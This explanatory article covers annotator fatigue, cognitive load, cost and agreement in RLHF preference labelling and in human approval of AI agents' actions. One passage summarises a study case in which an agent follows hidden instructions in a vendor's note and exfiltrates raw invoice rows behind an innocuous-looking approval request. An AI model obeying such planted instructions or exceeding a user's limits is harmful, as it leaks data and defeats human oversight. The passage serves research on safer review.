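# Annotator fatigue, cognitive load and the limits of human feedback at scale

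## What human feedback asks of people

In machine learning, human feedback is judgement that people supply to help a system learn or to check its work. A person might mark a film review as positive or negative, pick the better of two chatbot answers, score a finished model, or allow a software agent to delete a file. Developers need a very large number of these judgements, but the people who make them have limited time and attention, and AI systems produce outputs far faster than anyone can read them.

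People who give feedback do four kinds of work. In labelling, an annotator attaches a category to each item in a dataset, and a model learns to reproduce the categories. In preference comparison, an annotator says which of two model responses to the same prompt is better. In evaluation, people grade a model's outputs to find out how good the model is. In deployment, a reviewer checks what a working system produces or proposes to do, and can reject it. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when an output or action cannot take effect until a person has judged it.

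One workforce often does several of these jobs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They wrote example answers, ranked the model's outputs and carried out the main evaluations. The form for each output had a quality rating from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether the output made things up and whether it gave harmful advice.

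### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. At that stage it continues whatever text it is given, which is a poor way to answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer.

Suppose a user asks for a plain explanation of compound interest, and the model writes two answers, A and B, which an annotator reads side by side. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes common designs in which the annotator then picks a point on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner. If several annotators judged the same pair, developers also have to combine their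 verdicts, for example by majority vote.

The winner goes into the training data for a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two such numbers gives a predicted probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probabilities to the answers people preferred. The language model then answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. For InstructGPT, people ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement-learning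 stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so annotators' preferences affected it only through the reward model's predictions of them.

OpenAI also tried to collect more comparisons per sitting by showing annotators between four and nine answers at once and asking for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but those pairs overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely to predict new ones well.

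The procedure assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators recovers the true signal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) spells out this assumption and argues that it holds to varying degrees, and that some labels carry a weak signal or none. The stored data doesn't show which labels these are, because "A won" looks the same whether the annotator read both answers twice or clicked on the left-hand one at the end of a long shift.

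### From a proposed action to a click

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like run commands, edit files and send messages. The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask a person for approval before it takes a consequential action.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, shows what such a request looks like. Before the agent runs a project's tests, a box appears with the description "Run the test suite", the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four options. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that allows similar commands in every later session on that project. A third option hands future decisions to an automated classifier. "No" blocks the command. If the user types a reason, the agent reads it and tries another approach; otherwise, it normally stops and waits.

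Approving an agent's request takes effect immediately, whereas a preference label reaches the model weeks later as one among thousands. The approval can also be much harder to judge than it looks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this last request cannot tell that it breaks the original instruction.

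Requests of this kind also pile up, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Since August 2026, the automated classifier has been the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans, so many users now see approval requests only if they choose to.

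### Load, fatigue, boredom and low effort

At least four different things can make a judge careless, and people tend to call all of them "fatigue." A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Cognitive load is the mental effort a judgement takes as someone makes it, and it is present from the first item of the day. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny agent actions, 20 on each of four screen designs, and measured load with the NASA-TLX, a six-item questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. The average score was 27.3 for people who saw a bare description of the action and 44.3 for people who also saw a full log of what the agent had done. The median decision took 16.3 seconds in the first group and 38.6 in the second. Reducing load means changing the task, for example by cutting what a person must read or arranging it better.

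Fatigue is a decline in performance, or in willingness to make an effort, that builds up as a person works. Cognitive load can contribute to it, and *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* traces mental fatigue to long periods of overload. The two are still distinct, because an annotator can struggle with a hard comparison while fresh or fail at an easy one when tired. Breaks and shorter sessions are the natural response to fatigue.

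Boredom is a failure to keep attention on a simple, unstimulating task. Some researchers think it causes the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task, but others dispute this. If boredom is the cause, making the task easier could worsen the decline, and adding variety would probably work better.

Annotators can put in little effort even when they aren't tired. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving a quick, passable answer instead of a considered one. In its crudest form, "straightlining", a respondent picks the same option every time. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues collected evidence on whether better pay helps in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. Several studies found that performance bonuses didn't improve label quality, and others found that higher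 wages produced more labels but not better ones. Some labelling companies instead include items with known answers and screen out people who fail them.

*Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity* (Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues, 2015) tested whether fatigue is separate from low motivation in 18 healthy adults who played Sudoku regularly. The volunteers solved puzzles for two hours. Before, between and after the puzzle blocks, they took a memory test in which a run of digits flashed up and they had to name the missing one. Each correct answer earned between 1 and 50 points, which were converted into real money. Performance got worse as the session went on, and larger rewards did not make up the loss. The volunteers still responded to money, since it strongly affected their speed on a simple button-pressing task, where performance did not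 suffer after two hours of Sudoku.

The Sudoku result is decent evidence that extra pay cannot restore a tired person's accuracy, but it comes from only 18 people playing a digit game. An earlier experiment found that rewards restored performance after fatigue. Gergelyfi and colleagues object that it never tested the same rewards on rested people, so its result is hard to interpret. The theory is also unsettled. *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* notes that fatigue has no standard scientific definition, and that current research treats it as a signal of conflict between the present task and other goals, while older accounts described a depleted resource. If the goal-conflict view is right, a bonus late in a shift ought to help, though the Sudoku result suggests it would not.

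The causes are hard to tell apart in real annotation data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of sentiment labelling and measured how many identical labels each gave in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the late batches where long runs became more common. The paper interprets the runs as "autopilot", a symptom of fatigue, but boredom or low effort would explain them equally well. A change in the mix of texts could also lengthen the runs by itself. With three labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 if the labels are equally common and about 1.8 if one of them covers 60% of the items.

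*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust it more.

### Agreement and base rates

Projects often have no answer key, so they commonly check annotators against one another. Raw agreement overstates annotators' reliability, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this chance agreement.

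Take two annotators who read the same 100 chatbot answers, and suppose each marks 20 as harmful. They both mark the same 12, each marks 8 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 72. They agree on 84 answers out of 100. But if each had picked 20 at random, they would on average both mark 4 and both pass 64, which makes 68 agreements by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they actually filled:

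κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the paper calls "quite high". If either answer in a pair was equally likely to win, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.45, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

Two annotators who skim in the same way will make the same mistakes, so their labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. A low kappa is not always a fault either. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreement is a sensible test when annotators stand in for the designers' own judgement or report on a matter of fact. When they represent a population whose members differ, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to record.

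Accuracy can be misleading when the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are bad, is low. If 2 in every 100 proposed actions are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time.

This makes some figures hard to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Inattention may well explain that rate, but careful reviewers would approve about as many if nearly all the requests were safe. Experiments have the opposite problem. Half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers were unsafe, a far higher share than a reviewer would expect in ordinary work.

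### Whether review is feasible

The time and effort that human feedback takes depend on the number of outputs and how detailed each judgement must be. Time and effort affect accuracy, through the cognitive load of each judgement and the fatigue of making many. Whether human review is worthwhile at scale depends on its accuracy, its cost and the delay it adds.

Giving reviewers more evidence slows them down. At the median speeds that Hossain and colleagues measured, 1,000 approvals would take about four and a half hours with the bare prompt and almost eleven with the full log. The bare prompt saves time by leaving out the log, which contains evidence that a reviewer needs to spot the problem in cases like the invoice file. Hiring more people shortens the queue but costs more money. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one piece of human preference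 data costs roughly $1 to more than $10, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies have directly measured fatigue in RLHF work. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of none that had tried to quantify it in reinforcement-learning tasks. One reason they give is that researchers often test their methods on synthetic feedback, which a program generates from known scores without getting tired or distracted.

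The evidence has improved only a little. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked annotation time and loss of quality over long sessions of side-by-side comparison. It reports that its own labelling format took 15.7% less time than a plain A-or-B choice and lost less quality as sessions went on. But each format had just five annotators, so one unusually slow or careless person could account for much of the difference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, looked for evidence that strain on annotators alters their preferences. Most of the evidence they found on strain concerned content moderation and safety labelling, and they call direct evidence from preference ranking "limited".

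Outsiders can't easily study fatigue among RLHF annotators. The datasets usually contain the prompts, the responses and the preferred choice, often with timestamps, but seldom record workload, breaks or time on task. Companies also keep most of the data private. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

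Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from related tasks. Paid crowd labelling is probably the closest match because the repetition and pay are similar, although sorting a sentence into a category is less demanding than comparing two long answers. Psychology experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in field data, but they use puzzles and digit tests instead of annotation. Studies of people approving agents' actions can draw on very large numbers of real decisions, but these people are often working on their own projects and want the agent to proceed, which a hired annotator has no particular reason to want.

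## How the format and detail of a judgement set its time, cost and difficulty

The format of a feedback task determines how much an annotator reads, what they must keep in mind while judging a model's output, and what a developer can learn from the verdict. Six formats cover most feedback work, and projects often combine them.

| Format | What the person reads and keeps in mind | What training gets |
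| --- | --- | --- |
| Single rating | One output, plus a private sense of what each score means | A score, which developers can compare with other scores |
| Pairwise comparison | Two outputs, with the first still in memory during the second | Which of the two is better |
| Ranking | Every output in the set, and the order so far | An order, which developers split into overlapping pairs |
| Marking text spans | One or two outputs, with attention to where each fault lies | The location of good and bad passages, and often the kind of fault |
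| Step-by-step grading | A worked solution in sequence, with the earlier steps in mind | A verdict on each step as well as on the answer |
| Written or spoken reasons | The same outputs, plus the person's own grounds for the verdict | An explanation, which a standard reward model cannot use directly |

Step-by-step grading suits mathematics and code, where each part of a solution can be right or wrong. Someone who grades a ten-step proof gives ten verdicts from one reading, but the verdicts depend on each other. If step 3 contains a sign error, step 4 may still follow logically from step 3, and the grader has to decide whether step 4 is also wrong. A common rule is to stop at the first error, which spares the grader that decision and saves time.

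### From ten seconds to an hour

Pairwise comparison is the standard format in RLHF, and researchers have timed it on very different material. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people decide which of two captions better fitted its image. Each decision took about 9.5 seconds on average.

Chatbot conversations take longer to judge. To teach a language model to imitate individual judges, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 32 trained in-house annotators for *PERSONAJUDGE*. They used two sets of short conversations, one judged for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each set, 21 people judged 100 items apiece, choosing response A, response B or neither. The mean time per item was 57 seconds for helpfulness and 56 for harmlessness, and the medians were 47 and 48. These figures exclude idle pauses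 of more than 30 seconds, but some of those pauses could have been spent reading without touching the mouse, so the true times may be somewhat longer.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a source document, a deliberately challenging question about it and two long answers. A plain A-or-B choice took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes.

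Comparisons of professional work take the longest. *GDPval* (2025) is OpenAI's test of how well models do real tasks from a range of occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and justified their rankings in detail. A comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI released 220 tasks, so one comparison per task would take over 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks.

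All these people made much the same kind of choice, but the slowest took nearly 400 times as long as the quickest. Most of the difference probably comes from what they had to read and understand before choosing. Shortening the outputs can therefore reduce the cost of comparisons more than improving the rating interface.

More time didn't bring more agreement either. The GDPval experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader came within five points of that. InstructGPT's contractors, who judged much shorter texts, agreed 72.6% of the time. The tasks are too different to show how an extra hour affects accuracy, but two experts can clearly give the same work close attention and still disagree.

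### What a label costs

Lambert's 2026 estimate of $1 to more than $10 per human preference label is the best current guide to price. Wages explain only part of that price. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, a 57-second comparison costs 32 cents in labour and a 419-second one costs $2.33.

Actual pay in one academic study was close to the lower figure. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or at most 30 cents a judgement. Three people judged every pair, so a pair cost 90 cents before the website's fees.

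A company that buys labels also pays for recruitment, training, quality checks and the labelling firm's margin, which could easily raise the cost of a 32-cent judgement above a dollar. Expert grading costs much more. An hour-long comparison would cost $20 in wages at $20 an hour, and most professionals earn far more than that.

### How researchers measure load

Response time is a poor measure of mental effort because a slow answer can result from careful reading, a hard choice or a distraction, so researchers also use questionnaires and records of how people read.

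The NASA-TLX, which Hossain and colleagues used to compare approval screens, is the best-known workload questionnaire. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. People fill it in after the task, so it captures their impression of the whole sitting and can't show which item was hard. Few annotation studies include a workload questionnaire. The study by He and colleagues didn't, and they list this among its limitations.

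*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler set of five-point scales to measure load, and its results show why load has to be measured separately. Twenty-five people played a two-minute shooting game, then watched the recording while marking how their excitement rose and fell. In one version they marked the whole recording. In another they marked only clips where a model predicted their excitement would change, and in a third they could watch each clip before marking it.

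The clips alone brought little benefit over marking everything. With the preview, people had more to watch but reported less mental and physical load and more confidence in their answers. Marking one's own excitement is very different from comparing chatbot answers, but the same could plausibly happen there. If a designer cuts the context along with the work, people may need the saved effort to guess what is going on.

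De Langis and colleagues tracked annotators' reading more directly by blurring all the text on the screen, so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The software logged which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long. The study used 1,000 comparisons from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, with the prompt and two responses together averaging 356 words.

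People often stopped reading before the end of a response. They rarely skipped the opening but skipped more words as the response went on, especially in the one they later rejected. They uncovered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. Even careful readers would uncover less than 100%, since people skip words like "a" and "the", but the cluster of skipped words near the end suggests that many had already decided which response they preferred.

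In 54% of trials, annotators returned to a section after leaving it. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases and the rejected one in 25%. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submission, which means that people more often confirmed their choice than reconsidered the rejected response.

Three annotators judged each pair, so the researchers could test which reading habits were associated with agreement. Agreement was low, at 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two annotators. Annotators who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. In this task, at least, a long response time suggested indecision more than care.

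Skipping text was not linked to disagreement. Annotators who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had uncovered 57%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality, and that must be right for many pairs, since a bad answer is often obvious from its first paragraph. But agreement can't show whether skimming harms quality, because two annotators who both stop before an error in the last sentence can agree on the wrong verdict.

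The blurred screen is an unnatural way to read, and some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down. But ordinary annotators may skim too. Annotators in a study by He and colleagues, which took its conversations from the same public dataset, averaged 57 seconds per item. If those items were about as long as the ones in the blurred-screen study, reading them in full at a typical 240 words a minute would take around 90 seconds. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of each response, which would make people read further but slow down every label.

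### Ratings and comparisons

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect people to find comparisons easier and to agree with each other more. The evidence for both advantages is mixed.

The eight people in Minni and colleagues' study took 10.2 seconds to rate a caption from 1 to 5 and about 9.5 seconds to compare two. The difference wasn't significant in the paper's own analysis, although the abstract describes comparisons as faster. When both captions described the same image, four of the eight people were slower at comparing than at rating.

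Minni and colleagues argue that a comparison involves about twice as much reading, so the decision itself must have been quicker. They also cite a study of paintings in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. That fits their view that comparisons help most when a judgement needs more thought. Another possible explanation is that comparisons save the most time when there is nothing to read, since a second painting takes only a glance. Comparing two long chatbot answers is more like comparing captions, because there is text to read.

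Ratings have another advantage, because developers can turn them into comparisons afterwards. Ten ratings took about 102 seconds and could in principle order 45 pairs, whereas ten comparisons took 95 seconds and ordered ten pairs. Tied ratings, however, leave pairs unordered. One participant gave seven captions a 1 and the other three a 5, which orders only 21 of the 45 pairs and does not show which caption was better when two were close in quality.

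Raters in the caption study agreed more often when comparing captions than when rating them. When Minni and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs, two raters agreed on the order 85% of the time (κ = 0.69), compared with 95% (κ = 0.85) for direct comparisons between captions of different images. Those direct comparisons were easy, however, because the two captions differed by an average of 2.6 points on the five-point scale, while the captions in the rating task were only about 1.4 points apart. For comparisons between captions of the same image, the average gap was 1.2 points and agreement was 90% (κ = 0.78). This still favours comparisons, but it is based on eight people and ten questions per task.

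A larger study with chatbot answers found neither rating responses separately nor comparing them in pairs clearly better. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) trained 33 people taking a graduate computer science course and gave them 720 conversations, each with two responses. The same people rated each response separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two and marked how much better the preferred one was. Two people judged each item.

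Agreement was similar in both formats. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. When Dsouza and Kovatchev reduced both formats to a choice of A, B or neither, annotators gave the same answer 54% of the time with ratings (kappa 0.38) and 59% with comparisons (kappa 0.40).

The two formats didn't produce the same labels, though. A person's ratings implied the same choice as their comparison only 60% of the time, barely more than the agreement between two different people. Most of the mismatches involved a "neither" in one format, and reversals made up about 12% of cases. Most items that caused strong disagreement in one format didn't in the other. Day-to-day shifts in preference may explain some of this, but Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two tasks measure somewhat different things. A person might give two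 answers a 4 each when they see them separately, and notice only when comparing them that one avoids the question.

A developer who can afford only one format should choose based on the data each produces. Comparisons suit a reward model that learns which of two answers people preferred. If the project needs to know whether either answer was good, ratings are more suitable.

### Ranking several outputs

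Ranking produces more judgements from the same reading. Once an annotator has read four answers, ordering all of them seems a better use of that effort than picking one.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured what the ordering costs. They showed Prolific participants sets of single words and timed two tasks. In the selection task, people picked the most positive word in the set and labelled it positive or negative. In the ranking task, they put all the words in order and drew a line between the positive and the negative ones. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had data from 83 participants for selection and 63 for ranking. For a set of n words, the times in seconds fitted these formulas:

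selection = 4.01 + 0.63n

ranking = −0.32 + 4.41n

An extra word added 0.6 seconds to a selection and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. With four words, selecting took about 6.5 seconds and ranking took 17.3 seconds, while labelling a single word took 4.4 seconds.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then simulated annotators to see how many answers a classifier would need to reach 75% accuracy. It needed 1,310 single labels, 468 selections from four words, or 191 rankings of four words. Ranking cut the number of questions by 85% compared with single labels, but each ranking takes longer. At the speeds measured in real people, the single labels would take 95 minutes, the rankings 55, and the selections slightly less, at 51.

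Ranking becomes the better choice again with larger sets. The researchers calculate that, of the options they considered, ranking ten words at a time would teach the classifier most per second. They assume that people answer the hundredth question as well as the first, but acknowledge that fatigue could make this untrue. Words are also unusually easy to rank because all ten fit on the screen at once. People can't take in ten long answers at a glance, so the time needed to rank them may grow faster with the size of the set than the formula predicts.

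A ranking contains less information than its number of pairs suggests, which is why InstructGPT's overlapping pairs caused trouble in training. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third pair adds no information. Nine answers form 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 independent yes-or-no answers could.

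Ranking may also make the top choice less reliable. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators who had spent at least six months judging summaries first picked the best of five. They then ranked as many of the top summaries as they wished, on a new screen that also let them highlight words. The second task took longer, and average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46.

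Gooding and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the heavier load of ranking and partly to the unfamiliar screen. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so lack of practice accounts for some of the fall. Because they changed the task and the screen together, the pilot can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from ranking. The pilot also gives reason for caution about asking annotators what they find helpful, since all six praised the highlighting tool in written feedback but one had never used it.

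### When extra detail is cheap

The rankings support the idea that more detailed judgements take more work, but the text-span study is the best evidence against it.

CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked in both answers, tick boxes to say why, and then choose the better answer with a brief explanation. This took 455 seconds on average, only 36 seconds more than a plain choice between the answers. They suggest that the extra time was small because the plain choice was already hard. Annotators had to read everything closely and work out what was wrong with each answer, so the highlights mostly recorded what they had already noticed.

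Thirty-six seconds is still surprisingly short, because the average pair received about ten highlights and forty ticks, and few people could add all of those in that time after reading. Annotators probably marked passages as they read, and may have deliberated less at the end because the faults were already marked. The dataset came from only four annotators, so another team might show a larger gap.

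The highlights become training data when a language model rewrites the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite forms a new pair, with the improved version as the winner. Annotators disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average, so one sitting could produce 9.4 rewritten pairs plus the original comparison. The cost per pair depends on which of these count as useful:

| What counts as a pair | Pairs per sitting | Seconds per pair | Labour at $20 an hour |
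| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain comparison, no highlights | 1 | 419 | $2.33 |
| Every rewrite plus the comparison | 10.4 | 44 | $0.24 |
| Every rewrite | 9.4 | 48 | $0.27 |
| One fully rewritten version of each answer | 2 | 228 | $1.26 |

CH-Wang and colleagues say their method is more than nine times faster per pair, which matches the second row, but they caution against simply counting pairs. Their training results fit the last row better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each kind of data, had people compare the models' answers, and used the comparisons to give each model a score on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Training on 277 plain comparisons gave a score of 1465, and the same number of full rewrites gave 1612. Using all 1,303 single-passage rewrites raised this only to 1634, a further gain that wasn't statistically significant.

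The rewritten pairs helped mainly because each one was better, and having nearly five times as many added little. On the conservative count, highlighting cut the annotator's time per pair by 46% and also produced a better model. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The best model's 169-point lead over plain comparisons would normally mean winning about 73% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or about 51% to 81%.

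Explaining a judgement can take far longer than making it. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators finished judging and then watched a replay of their own mouse movements, explaining each decision aloud. This added an average of 275 seconds per item for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, about five times as long as the judgement itself. For one set of 2,100 judgements, the verdicts took around 33 hours and the explanations another 160 to 180. The researchers describe the mental effort as substantial and let annotators pause after every ten items.

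Adding people's spoken reasons modestly improved a language model's predictions of their verdicts. Given only examples of a person's past verdicts, the model correctly predicted that person's new verdicts on helpfulness 50.1% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With the reasons added, accuracy rose to 53.7%. On harmlessness, it rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. The benefit of extra examples levelled off after about four, so a project could collect reasons for only a handful of items per person.

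Much of the cost came from returning to each item after the decision. CH-Wang and colleagues collected brief explanations in the same sitting as the verdict, and de Langis and colleagues offered a multiple-choice list of reasons, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise". Neither method captures as much as five minutes of speech, but people could answer while they still remembered the texts clearly.

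Giving more detail therefore takes little extra work when annotators are recording something they have already worked out, and much more when they have to go through the material again or make new decisions. The proportional increase in time also depends on how long the basic judgement takes. Thirty-six extra seconds add 9% to a seven-minute comparison, but would add 63% to one that takes 57 seconds. Short chatbot answers also contain fewer passages to mark, so highlighting them would probably take less time and yield less information.

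CH-Wang and colleagues raise the possibility of dropping the comparison and having people mark up a single answer. That would remove a large share of the reading, the most expensive part of the job. But they included the comparison partly to force careful reading, and without it annotators might highlight the first few faults and move on.

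## How judgement changes over hours and weeks of work

An annotator who spends 57 seconds on a comparison in the morning may work faster by the afternoon and judge less well. The oldest research on this question began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth started to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. This was the first experiment on this decline, which is called the vigilance decrement.

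Mackworth, who published his first results in 1948, also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. A half-hour break, a telephone call or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or even remove it. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025).

Half an hour is too long to be a safe working limit, though. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a later test in which people watched a stream of pictures and responded to the 10% that stayed on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection started to fall within three minutes. The familiar curve, in which performance falls steeply and then levels off, is a group average. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow it closely, so a manager can't use it to predict when a particular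 annotator's performance will start to decline.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A reviewer who misses more bad items late in a session may have become worse at recognising them, or more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is bad. Bad items give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before flagging an item. If a hit is a bad item that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is a good item that the reviewer flags, then:

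d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 100 are harmful. At the pace and accuracy of a fresh reviewer, they flag 80 of the harmful answers and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate 10%, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Late in the day, on a similar set of answers, the hit rate has dropped to 65%. At least three different changes could produce that drop:

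| | Harmful answers flagged (of 100) | Harmless answers flagged (of 900) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh reviewer | 80 | 90 (10%) | 2.1 |
| Stricter criterion | 65 | 36 (4%) | 2.1 |
| Lower sensitivity | 65 | 90 (10%) | 1.7 |
| Some answers passed unread | 65 | 73 (8%) | 1.8 |

In the second row, the reviewer can tell harmful answers from harmless ones as well as before, but now wants more evidence before flagging an answer. The remedy is to move the criterion back, for example by showing the reviewer which harmful answers they missed. If that works, hits return to 80% and false alarms to 10%.

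The same remedy would work less well in the third row, where the reviewer really has become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. To catch 80 harmful answers again at a d′ of 1.7, the reviewer would have to flag about 20% of the harmless ones, or roughly 180 answers instead of 90. This reviewer needs rest, or a display that makes the harm easier to see.

The last row shows a reviewer who judges as well as ever but lets about 19% of the answers through unread. Hits and false alarms fall by the same proportion. Someone who calculated d′ from the totals would conclude that sensitivity had fallen and the criterion had tightened, when neither had changed for the answers the reviewer read. Klein and Feltmate trace this possibility to Jerison and Pickett, who argued in a 1963 paper that researchers should ask whether people were still looking at the display at all.

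### A sixty-year dispute

Psychologists have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether the vigilance decrement is caused by a stricter criterion or by a fall in sensitivity (d′). Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d′ held steady. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell, even in a version of the task where the criterion could not matter.

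In the late 1970s, Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, but the criterion tightened in all kinds of task. A 1995 review by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the large majority of 138 experimental conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss.

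Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses in sensitivity could be artefacts. People in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, so when they become stricter, their hits drop while their false alarms have little room to fall, and the calculation shows lower sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to spot words for four-legged animals. One group saw mostly names of objects, with a few names of other creatures mixed in as lures to prompt false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to four-legged animals and lures, the criterion had tightened but sensitivity had not fallen.

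Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts. They note that a re-analysis of one large dataset found evidence of lapses rather than the loss of sensitivity it had appeared to show. But they think it goes too far to reject sensitivity loss entirely. The shift to a stricter criterion is better established and easier to correct. To identify that shift, a project must count false alarms as well as misses, which requires some items known to be positive and some known to be negative.

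### Overload, underload and motivation

One explanation for the decline is overload, meaning that close monitoring is hard work and drains limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. Several experiments support this by finding steeper declines on harder tasks, and sleep loss also makes the decline worse. Another explanation is underload, meaning that the work is so dull that attention drifts to other thoughts. This fits other experiments in which people sometimes did better when a second task or more varied material made the job more demanding.

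The two accounts recommend opposite changes to an annotation task, and the evidence that an intermediate load works best is mixed. One study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found a marked decline under low and high load and none at an intermediate level, but they add that the result doesn't always replicate.

Motivational accounts deny that resources run down. On the opportunity-cost view, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, and the task seems less worthwhile the longer it goes on. This would explain why rewards can revive performance. But the revival is brief, which fits the Sudoku experiment by Gergelyfi and colleagues, where larger payments didn't offset the effects of two hours of puzzles.

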